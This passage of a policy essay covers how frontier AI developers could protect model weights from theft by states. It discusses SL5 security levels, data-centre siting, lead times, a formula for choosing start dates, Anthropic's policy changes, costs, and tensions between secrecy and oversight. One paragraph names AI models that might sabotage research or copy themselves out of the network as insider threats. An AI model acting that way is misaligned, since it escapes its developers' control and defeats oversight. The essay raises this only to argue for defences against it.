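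Couriers may be better suited to reinforcement learning, which Thiergart and colleagues offer as a speculative example. Much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and one site can do this while another trains the model on the results. Ten thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second produce about 170 gigabytes of text a day, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A courier would still have to bring updated weights back to the first site. Each of those trips would take a full copy of the model outside the guarded buildings, protected only by encryption and the courier's honesty.

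The alternative is to secure a network link, but the SL5 Task Force is not sure this would work against a leading state. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private optical cables between sites are highly vulnerable to established state methods that are not public.

The rule would impose little burden if a whole training run fits at one site. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A single site with 100,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could perform that many operations in 29 days. Harris and Harris estimate that three to five gigawatts could run about two million H100s, so 100,000 would need 150 to 250 megawatts, roughly the capacity of the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi.

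The conflict becomes serious if one training run needs several gigawatts. The Institute for Progress expected single training clusters of up to five gigawatts, and few places can supply that much power. A developer that kept a run at one site with half the power it wanted would take about twice as long to train the model, while a less careful competitor could use two sites.

### Proposals to write security into the building boom

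The Institute for Progress proposes that the US government use developers' need for electricity to get them to accept stronger security. In "Special Compute Zones", the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, companies would commit to protecting their technology from foreign states. The Institute argues that a developer that pays for such protection when its rivals don't may fall behind them, so the government should make security commercially worthwhile.

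It also argues that thieves are less likely to try, or to succeed, in the United States because American intelligence agencies have more resources and can respond at home. That is an advantage over the Gulf, although Chinese hackers have stayed inside American telephone and utility networks for years.

The offer appeals to companies only while they have trouble getting power without it. In early 2025 the institute estimated that a five-gigawatt cluster would be around 50 times the size of the largest then operating, which was roughly 100 megawatts. xAI has since planned a one-gigawatt site. Companies that find their own power do not need the zones, and the government has no equivalent offer for sites already running.

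The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand state attackers, and that those outside the West will be especially vulnerable. It wants a security standard for AI data centres that starts with current best practice and gradually becomes strict enough to stop state attackers. Governments could make the standard a condition of contracts and exports, and outsiders could check claims of "rigorous security" against it. However, the United States relaxed its export rules for the UAE before any such standard existed. The institute also recommends moving the supply of important components out of China, but Harris and Harris think this would take years.

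According to the Foundation for American Innovation, existing standards fall short because most assume that the important traffic goes into and out of a building, where security tools can inspect it. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic is between the machines themselves, and it moves too fast for many of those tools. The foundation suggests adding AI-specific rules to established standards, much as the SL5 draft does. But it studied only sites with a single owner and a single tenant. At Abilene or in Abu Dhabi, a standard would also have to specify which company is responsible for each control and who checks it.

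### Changing the terms later

Developers may reasonably reply that they can renegotiate contracts. They are among the industry's largest customers, and Harris and Harris found that operators generally provide the security their customers require. A landlord would probably agree to more guards or a separate entrance if the developer paid. Even the UAE is redesigning its campus after six months of war.

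A developer also does not need to protect all its computing equally. Under the SL5 draft, lower-risk models and systems that do not handle the protected weights stay outside the enclaves. If a developer had five gigawatts of computing and needed one 200-megawatt site for its most dangerous model, it could sign ordinary contracts for the other 96%.

This is a strong argument against securing every data centre to SL5, but it holds only if the developer keeps the dangerous model off the other 96%. If the developer sells access to the model from twenty sites, all twenty must hold the weights, and a thief can target the least secure one. A developer that expected large profits from the model would be under pressure to sell access this widely.

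Renegotiating a contract works better for changing staff and procedures than for changing land and buildings. Agreeing to new terms does not move a fence or put shielding inside a finished wall, and another tenant may refuse to leave. A developer that asks for changes after finding that its model is dangerous will also be in a weak bargaining position, because the landlord will know how urgently it needs them.

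A developer could instead reserve these rights when it first signs. It could ask for the option to take over a whole building, approve everyone who enters, reject certain suppliers and replace the accelerators early. It would still have to choose at least one site based on its distance from public land, its owner and its country, even if another site could offer power sooner. It would also have to get shielding into that site's design before construction began.

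## When the work has to start

A developer that wants a secure site, suitable chips and vetted staff ready by the time its first dangerous checkpoint exists has to allow for the full lead time. If that checkpoint will exist at the end of 2029 and the preparations take three years, work has to start by the end of 2026.

Nobody knows T, so the developer can only choose a target date and accept that it will probably be ready too early or too late. The best date depends on which mistake is worse.

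### Choosing a date to be ready

Let c be the cost of each year the developer is ready early, which covers guards, unused space and slower research while there is nothing dangerous to protect. Let k be the cost of each year the developer is late, which is roughly the chance of a theft that year multiplied by the harm the theft would do. To use invented figures, if the yearly chance of a theft is 10% and the theft would do $90 billion of harm, k is $9 billion.

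Now suppose the developer plans to be ready on date r and considers waiting one more day. If no dangerous checkpoint exists by r, waiting saves a day of c. If one does exist, waiting costs a day of k. Let F(r) be the chance that T falls before r. On average, waiting saves c × (1 − F(r)) and costs k × F(r), so the developer should keep moving the date back until the two are equal:

F(r) = c / (c + k)

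Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order papers before knowing how many people will buy one.

If being ready a year late is as bad as being ready a year early, the developer should aim to be ready by the date at which it thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous checkpoint already exists. If being a year late is nine times as bad, it should aim for the date at which that chance is 10%. A developer can therefore have good reason to be ready in 2027 even if it believes a dangerous model probably won't arrive before 2030.

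The rule is useful only to someone who assigns k a finite value. Anyone who regards the harm from a theft as unlimited will conclude that work should start immediately, whatever the forecast. The formula also assumes that the harm from starting late grows steadily with each month of delay, but a thief who copies the weights in the first month has little need to copy them again.

### An example with invented numbers

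Suppose that some years ago a developer put the chance of a dangerous checkpoint at 2% by the end of 2025, 5% by the end of 2026, 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2028, 33% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2030. If c = 1 and k = 9, the developer should be ready when the chance reaches 10%, at the end of 2027. If the work takes L = 3 years, the developer should have started at the end of 2024.

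| Cost of a late year (early year = 1) | Chance of danger by the ready date | Be ready by end of | Start by end of, if L = 2 | Start by end of, if L = 3 | Start by end of, if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 | 2025 |
| 2 | 33% | 2029 | 2027 | 2026 | 2024 |
| 4 | 20% | 2028 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| 9 | 10% | 2027 | 2025 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 19 | 5% | 2026 | 2024 | 2023 | 2021 |

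Each extra year of lead time moves the start a year earlier. The ratio k, which is how many times worse it is to be a year late than a year early, has a weaker effect. Raising it from 9 to 19 moves the start only one year earlier. With a three-year lead time, a developer that had done nothing by the end of 2026 would be on time only if it thought being a year late was at most twice as bad as being a year early.

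The start date depends more on the early part of the forecast than on the middle. Suppose a second developer also expects a 50% chance by the end of 2030, but is more confident about the date and puts the chance at only 10% by the end of 2029. With the same costs and lead time, it could start at the end of 2026, two years after the first developer. When being late is worse than being early, uncertainty about the date is a reason to start sooner.

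A developer should also update the forecast as time passes without a dangerous model. If none has appeared by the end of 2026, the developer removes the 5% chance it had given to one appearing by then and adjusts the remaining chances to match. It would then reach its 10% point around the middle of 2028 instead of the end of 2027. The work would still have to start in mid-2025.

Lead time is also uncertain, and the same formula can account for that. The latest start that would have been in time is T − L, so the developer should start on the date s for which the chance that T − L falls before s equals c/(c + k). Suppose protection has a two-thirds chance of taking two years and a one-third chance of taking five, which still averages three. Starting at the end of 2024 would then have a 14% chance of being too late. To reduce that to 10%, the developer would have to start about eight months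 earlier, around April 2024.

Estimates for single items can also make the total wait look too short, because the developer has to wait for the slowest item. If a building and a chip are each independently equally likely to take two years or four, each takes three years on average, but waiting for both takes three and a half years on average.

### After the start date has passed

A developer that has missed its start date can shorten the lead time L, delay the training run, or train the model before its weights are secure. In the example, work that began at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2029. If no dangerous model had appeared by the time the work began, there would be about a 30% chance of one appearing before the work finished. If the dangerous training run were due at the end of 2027, the work would finish two years too late. The developer could close that gap by cutting the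 lead time to two years and delaying the run by one year.

The most optimistic published estimate of a shortened L is about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5. It comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the US government then makes security a top priority. Dean counts the weights as protected against a class of attacker if there is a 95% probability that security would stop that class from stealing them within two months.

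That seems too fast. Dean assumes AI systems with superhuman skill in cybersecurity, which could rewrite software quickly but could not pour concrete or manufacture chips. An expert whom Harris and Harris interviewed thought SL4 alone would take at least 18 months. In Dean's anonymous polls at workshops, security professionals broadly agreed that SL5 would need government help, and there was some agreement that it would take top-priority help and more than six months. Dean's forecast that American companies would reach level 3 in 2026 has held up better. Faisal reports that reviewers now place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level.

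A developer can delay the run on its own, and Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November 2026. Accounts differ on whether it is delaying training or release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to release, partly to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a pause on general release.

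The difference matters for theft, because a delay to release alone leaves the finished weights in storage, where a thief can copy them.

A six-week delay is about 4% of a three-year lead time. It is long enough to fix software and tighten access, but not to build a shielded hall. CyberScoop reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay could be longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. A company that relied on delay alone to reach SL5 would have to hold back its models for years.

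### Published forecasts beside published targets

No developer has published its own probabilities for T, but several organisations have published dates for AI that can automate research. Those dates are a reasonable stand-in, because a model that could do this would be dangerous if stolen. Anthropic, for example, describes AI that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself, which could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power.

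| Who | Kind of statement | What it concerns | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company forecast | AI that automates or greatly speeds up top research teams | Plausible as soon as early 2027 |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Company forecast | AI that builds the next generation of AI by itself | Perhaps one to two years away, as quoted in March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Company forecast | Automated AI researchers | By 2028 |
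| METR | Outside measurement | Length of task that AI can complete | Doubling about every 3.6 months |
| Anthropic | Company target | Most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |
| Dean | Outside forecast | Level 5 protection of weights, after an emergency government effort | Around the end of 2027 |
| SL5 Task Force | Non-profit's target | Developers able to reach SL5 | 2028 or 2029 |

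Thiergart and colleagues cite the OpenAI date and the remark by Anthropic's chief executive to explain why they want SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. But SL5 would be ready in time only if automated research arrived late in the forecast range and SL5 arrived early in its target range. If both came in 2028, there might be no gap, but if automated research arrived in early 2027 and SL5 at the end of 2029, the model would lack SL5 protection for nearly three years.

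Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that any developer with AI as capable as Anthropic forecasts be able to argue that theft, even by a leading state, will not make catastrophic harm much more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with SL4. If reaching SL4 takes 18 months to two years, a developer that wanted it by early 2027 had to start in the first half of 2025 or soon after.

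However, SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it if other companies don't. Its plan for this stage is mainly research on extreme security, centralised records of AI development and better testing. Its largest programme of security repairs is due in July 2027, several months after the company thinks automated research becomes plausible.

Company forecasts deserve some suspicion, because a company raising money benefits if investors expect its technology to soon become much more valuable. Anthropic's wording also gives no probability. But "as soon as" describes the early part of a forecast, which is the part the start-date rule depends on. If Anthropic means at least a 10% chance by the end of 2027, its view is close to the invented forecast above. If it means 1%, the start date could be considerably later.

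METR's measurements are more independent. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

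At the November rate, task length would double ten times during a three-year lead time, from 27 hours to about 27,600, or 14 years of one person's working time. Few trends last through ten doublings, and METR's figures do not establish at what task length a model becomes dangerous. But the calculation shows that a developer ordering a site now can learn little from today's tests about the models it will have when the site is finished.

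Forecasts can also change faster than security can be built. On 14 January 2026, a METR researcher made predictions about AI progress that year. By the next month, the predictions for software engineering already seemed much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). If a developer decides that a dangerous model will arrive a year earlier than it had forecast, the security work must also start a year earlier, and that date may already have passed.

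### Why a promise to upgrade can fail

A developer can avoid forecasting T by promising to improve its security once a test shows that its models have reached a certain capability. Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in September 2023. Anthropic calls such promises "if-then" commitments. If a model passes a capability threshold, then the company brings in stricter safeguards.

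The approach is attractive because nobody pays for protection until there is evidence of danger. Let W be the time between the test result and the first dangerous checkpoint, and let L be the lead time for protection. If W is at least L, the developer can order protection when the result comes in and have it ready in time. If W is shorter, the developer must stop training for L − W. With six months of warning and a three-year lead time, the stop lasts two and a half years.

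Anthropic's early policy was meant to provide some warning by having the company test for dangerous abilities while its models were still a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example rate used in a later edition of the policy, a sixfold margin lasts ln 6 / ln 9 of a year, or about ten months. Because the early policy allowed three months between tests, the warning could shrink to about seven months. If faster AI research doubled the pace of progress, the full margin would last only about five months.

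Seven to ten months was a sensible margin for ASL-3, which Anthropic could implement largely through software and procedures, but it is far too short to construct a building or develop a new chip. A test that gave three years' warning would have to detect the danger in a model trained with 1/729 of the dangerous model's effective compute, and such a small training run would probably produce few signs of it.

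In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict how far away a threshold was with its techniques. It replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

Test results can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, which it could do because they were affordable. A company would find it harder to spend billions on a secure site, or stop training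 for years, in response to an ambiguous result.

### Anthropic's February 2026 change

A developer can keep a promise to upgrade its security even with little warning if it also promises to pause development until the upgrade is ready. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protection in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original wording about having to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

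Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. It argued mainly that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive also questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

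Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and the November delay suggests it means this.

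The change makes an early start on weight security more important. Under the old policy, a developer that needed three years to build the protection and had six months' warning of a dangerous model was supposed to stop training for the other two and a half years. Without that obligation, it may train the model before the protection is finished. The argument about competitors is also much weaker against early preparation than against a pause, because a company can keep training models while it orders a building and negotiates with chip makers.

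Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes security goals with dates. This has one advantage over a trigger, because a developer can set a date three years ahead without waiting for a test result. But Anthropic describes these as public goals and not hard commitments, and it has already moved the date for planning its isolated-network prototype.

### Preparing now and activating later

A developer can start early on protections that take years to build, because they are little burden while unused. It can leave off the rules that would most disrupt daily work until it needs them, because it can adopt those quickly.

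Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 draft for this approach, which is why they set a six-month target for activation. The Institute for Security and Technology gives a range of three to six months. Applied to the protections in the draft, the division might look like this:

| Slow work to do early | Disruptive rule to activate later |
|---|---|
| Build the shielding and mantraps into one site | Make all sensitive work take place there |
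| Install hardware that can limit outgoing data | Set the limit low enough to stop a thief |
| Rebuild research tools to work in isolation | Disconnect the network |
| Vet the people who may handle the weights | Require constant escorts for everyone else |
| Get security features into future chips | Refuse to run the model on other chips |

This approach lowers the cost of being ready early. If a site that is built but not yet under full restrictions costs 0.2 a year in the example, instead of 1, the developer should be ready when the chance of danger reaches about 2%, not 10%. In the invented forecast, that moves the date from the end of 2027 to the end of 2025. The approach also makes a trigger useful again, because a warning of seven to ten months is much too short for construction but just long enough for a six-month activation. At the doubled pace of progress, a five-month warning would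 be too short even for activation, so the developer should set the activation trigger well below the threshold it fears.

RAND (2024) generally recommends putting mature versions of one security level's controls in place before spending on the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises an organisation that needs to climb several levels within a few years to identify the higher-level measures that take longest and start them in parallel with the lower-level work.

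A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends this to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better AI, which researchers carry in their heads. It advises organisations that may need strong protection within several years to prepare secure facilities, staff screening and supply-chain checks now, even if they are unsure what level they will need. Its top security level includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work on the insights and living quarters on site. Few researchers would accept these rules years before they were needed. The experts it consulted disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, and those with a background in ordinary cybersecurity were more doubtful about advanced physical measures than those from intelligence agencies.

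This agreement among sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people wrote several of them. Sella Nevo is an author of both RAND studies. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force and co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which lists securing weights among the work that must start early if governments are to have the option of a treaty on AI. The case for starting slow items first therefore rests on their lead times.

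Preparing without activating also leaves some gaps. A device that a spy plants in a wall during construction will still be there after activation, so guards and checks on builders have to start on the first day of construction. An activation that nobody has practised may fail when researchers find that their tools don't work, which can lead to long-lasting exceptions like Google's. A developer could reduce this risk by running real work under the full rules for a week or two each year and fixing whatever breaks.

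Somebody must also decide to activate the security measures. The decision would probably come just as a new model was expected to bring large profits, when slowing research would be most expensive. A developer could make it less tempting to delay by fixing the trigger in advance and giving an outside body the power to confirm that its models have reached it.

### A national sprint

Companies may not prepare early enough by themselves. In the proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo argues that they risk falling behind less careful rivals and bear only part of the harm if a state steals or tampers with their models. Nevo therefore wants the US government to run a two- to three-year sprint toward SL5, with the White House coordinating the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others.

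The sprint would develop the tools for SL5 without requiring anyone to use them immediately. Government researchers would work on tamper-resistant hardware and on ways to find and fix flaws in AI companies' software. Agencies would design better screening for staff, which might require changes to employment law. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws and physical break-ins, so that developers could find weaknesses before an enemy did.

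Nevo argues that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI progress, which makes the proposal easier for companies to accept. The proposal still needs money and political attention long before there is proof of danger. Nevo estimates that the full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them, much as they do at national laboratories.

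A sprint that began at the end of 2026 would finish between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. This matches the SL5 Task Force's target but is later than most of the forecasts for automated research. The full-scale data centres might come later still, because Nevo wants successful prototypes first. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (RAND, 2026), a July interview, Nevo said RAND had given the government and frontier developers recommendations for data centres that could withstand the most capable states. Those recommendations can shorten the design stage, but the data centres still have to be built.

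The prototypes, which would be small sites that could run a model but not pretrain one, might help sooner. Nevo suggests that they could also serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out to be critical only after training. If such a site already existed, the developer could move the weights there within days. The developer would then have to delete every other copy, and the move would not undo an earlier theft.

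## What early protection costs, and whether waiting is cheaper

The case for starting early depends partly on the cost of each early year, c in the start-date formula. There is little public evidence about this cost. No frontier developer has published the price of a site built to SL4 or SL5, or a measurement of how much isolation slows its research. Anthropic measured lost productivity in its prototype environments in 2026 but has not published the results.

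The public estimates are rough. In a sprint proposal published by IFP, Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. According to the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development and a massive investment.

A hypothetical site for 100,000 H100s would cost $4.5 billion with ordinary security, at the Institute for Progress's early-2025 figure of $45,000 per chip. If stronger security added 20%, the developer would pay another $900 million. It would lose about as much by leaving the chips idle for ten months, so lost time may matter as much as the extra building cost.

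### Slower research and careless competitors

Isolation slows research mainly by adding steps. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so a researcher whose program fails there has to correct it outside and get it tested and signed again. An experiment that needs 15 attempts would take an afternoon if each attempt took 15 minutes, but almost four working days if each took two hours. Staff on the isolated network also lose access to the internet and outside AI tools, although an AI developer can run its own models there.

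Thiergart warned in a 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Thiergart also listed whether a developer at SL5 could keep running its models at all as an open question.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, has made the fullest case against such early protection. In a personal post on the change, Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that, within two years, there would be models that the old policy would have required the company to protect from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build that protection in two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. If Anthropic did this alone, less careful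 companies would carry on.

Karnofsky doesn't expect AI companies to agree to slow down together. He thinks many of them want to race, because some don't believe in the risks and others may accept them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*.

One careful developer can't keep a capability from a state if its competitors are careless. Suppose three developers have similar models, and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights to the state. If the chances are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one developer loses its weights. If one developer makes it impossible to steal its own weights, that chance only falls to 51%.

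These are good arguments against a long pause by one company, but they are weaker against preparing while research continues. If security against state attackers takes more than two years to build, a developer has to start at least that long before needing it. Some of the work barely affects researchers. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post for heads of security, suggests laying extra network cables without using them, recording which websites staff rely on (with their consent) and finding offline replacements, or trying out a secure way of using the weights. If engineers find a trial version too awkward, they can go back to the old method while someone improves the new one. A developer that waits until security is urgent will have to make everyone use the first version.

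A second invented example shows how much timing matters. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a competitor that does not isolate its research.

| How much isolation slows research | Time until the lead is gone | Lead lost if isolation lasts six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 years | 0.3 months |
| 20% | 30 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 3 months |

A developer that prepares early and isolates its research only when it needs to would therefore keep at least half its lead through the first six months in all three cases. If the competitor obtained the stolen weights, the developer could lose most of its lead at once.

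Preparation still takes time from people who are in short supply. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's push to meet its ASL-3 standard drew effort toward protecting weights, especially by limiting outgoing traffic, and away from small fixes that help against many kinds of attack. This is a reason to be careful about what the security team does first, but a weaker reason to delay constructing a building or making a request to a chip maker, because those depend mostly on other specialists.

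Waiting can also make a company less honest about its models. GovAI points out that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A developer that had already built most of the protection would have less reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed the threshold.

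A security rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that reaching SL5 while keeping American companies productive and competitive will take "unprecedented coordination". A security rule might be easier to agree on than a pause, because even a company that dismisses catastrophic risk does not want its model stolen. But a US rule would not bind developers in China, so it would still slow American companies relative to them.

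### Buying the wrong protection

A developer that builds a secure site now has to guess what it will need. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and training methods may change before anyone finishes the site. Karnofsky describes a similar difficulty at Anthropic, where the level of security above ASL-3 seemed so daunting and abstract that the company could either try "Hail Marys", which would probably waste a lot of resources, or improve its security bit by bit.

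For example, a developer that bought encryption devices for a secure network in 2025 might now have to update or replace them. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. However, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reports that US authorities did not consider the threat immediate or widespread.

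However, some of the other things a developer needs should keep their value for much longer.

| Asset | How long it is likely to stay useful | What could make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Land with power, set back from public roads | Decades | War or a change of government |
| Shielded walls and mantraps | Most of the building's life | Stricter rules, or racks that need more cooling than the walls allow for |
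| Vetted staff | As long as they stay and pass rescreening | Competitors hiring them |
| Research tools for an isolated network | A few years | New training methods |
| Accelerators | About four years | Better chips or new attacks |
| Encryption devices | Until their methods become unsafe | Advances in mathematics or computing |

The time ranges are rough judgements, but they suggest committing to the land, walls and staff first and buying most of the equipment last. If the developer never needs a secure site, it can still use the shielded hall for ordinary work or sell the land. Suppose $300 million of the earlier $900 million is for equipment that may become obsolete, and there is an even chance that all of it will need replacing before anyone uses it. Buying it early would waste an expected $150 million, most of which the developer can avoid by ordering late.

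This plan works less well for chips, because a developer has to ask for security features years before it can test whether they suit its work.

Developers also learn little by waiting unless someone is building and testing protections in the meantime. Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. If a mock-up showed that a locked rack protects weights as well as a separate building, developers could save far more than the mock-up cost.

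Some protections are useful against more than one danger. Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network as insider threats, and expect defences against them to overlap substantially with defences against states. For example, a physical limit on outgoing data would slow both a spy and a model trying to escape. A developer that overestimated foreign spies' interest in its weights would still have some use for that limit.

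### Leaving the work to AI

AI may soon be able to do much of the security work, in which case a developer that pays engineers to do it now is wasting money. Dean's forecast that reaching level 5 will take 12 months depends on this kind of help.

AI could greatly speed up the rewriting of old software. Moving a program to the language Rust, for example, can improve its security because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that intruders exploit. Nevo proposes research into rewriting software for security and notes that leading AI companies' codebases can reach billions of lines.

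To use invented figures, suppose one engineer supervising an AI model could port 500,000 lines of code in two weeks. Porting a billion lines would then take that engineer about 77 years, or 100 engineers about nine months. That assumes they could check the results as quickly as they ported the code, which would be harder for software that thousands of other programs depend on.

AI also helps defenders find flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these organisations mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within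 a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that attacks became rarer. Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share exploited falls by 60% without any drop in attacks. Public records may also miss the flaws that matter most here, because a state that quietly uses one against a single company has no reason to reveal it.

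The defenders in Mosk's study also had a better model than most attackers could get, but a state that stole the model's weights could use it too. Mosk cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. Nevo argues that attackers can use new tools quickly, while defenders often have to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate their use across critical systems.

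AI could also make state-level attacks cheaper. RAND's standard state operation involves a hundred people and up to $10 million. If AI let ten people do the same work, the operation might cost around $1 million, the budget RAND gives a crime syndicate. But a frontier developer can use its strongest model for defence months before outsiders get anything similar. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

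AI helps much less with physical work and with decisions that other people control. It can draft plans for a shielded hall but cannot build one, and it may speed up chip design without shortening the months a factory needs to produce the chips. It also cannot shorten the wait for US citizenship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. If a developer needs two years for software and three for a building, and does both at once, cutting the software work to two months still leaves it waiting three years.

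A model that could do most of this security engineering would also be well worth stealing, and thieves could target it before it had finished the work. A developer can reasonably postpone some large software rewrites until better models arrive, but it should not delay work on the building.

### Secrecy, scrutiny and control

A developer that keeps its most capable models behind guards and an air gap also makes it harder for the public to learn about them. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who feared that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. The SL5 draft would closely monitor staff who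 work near the weights and restrict what they do after they leave. Those rules are meant to stop spies, but they could also deter an employee from warning a journalist or regulator.

Tight security could also concentrate power. If only a few dozen people can operate a model, an executive or official who controls them can use the model with less chance that someone objects. Government help does not remove this danger. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says such help is probably necessary but risky in itself, and under Nevo's plan the government would own the full-scale sites.

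Foreign staff would bear more of the burden than their colleagues, because those with family abroad would have to report foreign contacts and travel much more often. Thiergart thinks that AI companies cannot rely only on US citizens, because they employ so many non-US technical staff, some of whom they cannot replace. The SL5 draft leaves open how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.

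A developer can protect weights without much of this secrecy. It can still publish test results, accidents and safety rules while using walls and limits on outgoing data. Keeping research ideas secret is more intrusive, because it restricts what people may say. A developer could apply the strictest personal rules only to the small group that can copy the weights, and judge foreign applicants individually. It would still be tempted to withhold embarrassing facts in the name of security, so governments should specify in advance what it must disclose and whom staff may safely warn.

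Independent evaluators could also test the models inside the secure area, without taking the weights away, and publish their findings after a check for security secrets. Even with outgoing data limited to 100 kilobits per second, a 100-page report with 3,000 characters a page would take only 24 seconds to send.

Outsiders could also share control of the model. The draft suggests a split key for important operations on the weights, and an evaluator or public body could hold one part so that company executives could not approve such an operation alone. The draft also requires accelerators that can prove to a remote party which firmware they are running. Gekker and colleagues think hardware that keeps custody of weights could help countries verify one another's commitments about who uses a model and how. These methods could give outsiders better evidence than a company's word, but they depend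 on hardware that developers cannot yet buy.

Evaluators inside the secure area would need vetting like anyone else, which creates a conflict of interest. A developer that decides who passes could exclude its critics, and one that provides the computers and escorts could slow the evaluators' work. An outside body should therefore choose and vet the evaluators, and the developer should have to give them enough computing time for the tests they think necessary.

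## Whether guarding weights helps if capability leaks by other routes

Early protection would be worth little if a state could get the same abilities without obtaining the weights. Even perfect security for the weights would not stop a rival state from training its own model on a developer's outputs, learning how the developer built the model, or waiting for someone to publish an equally good one for free.

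### The September 2026 advisory

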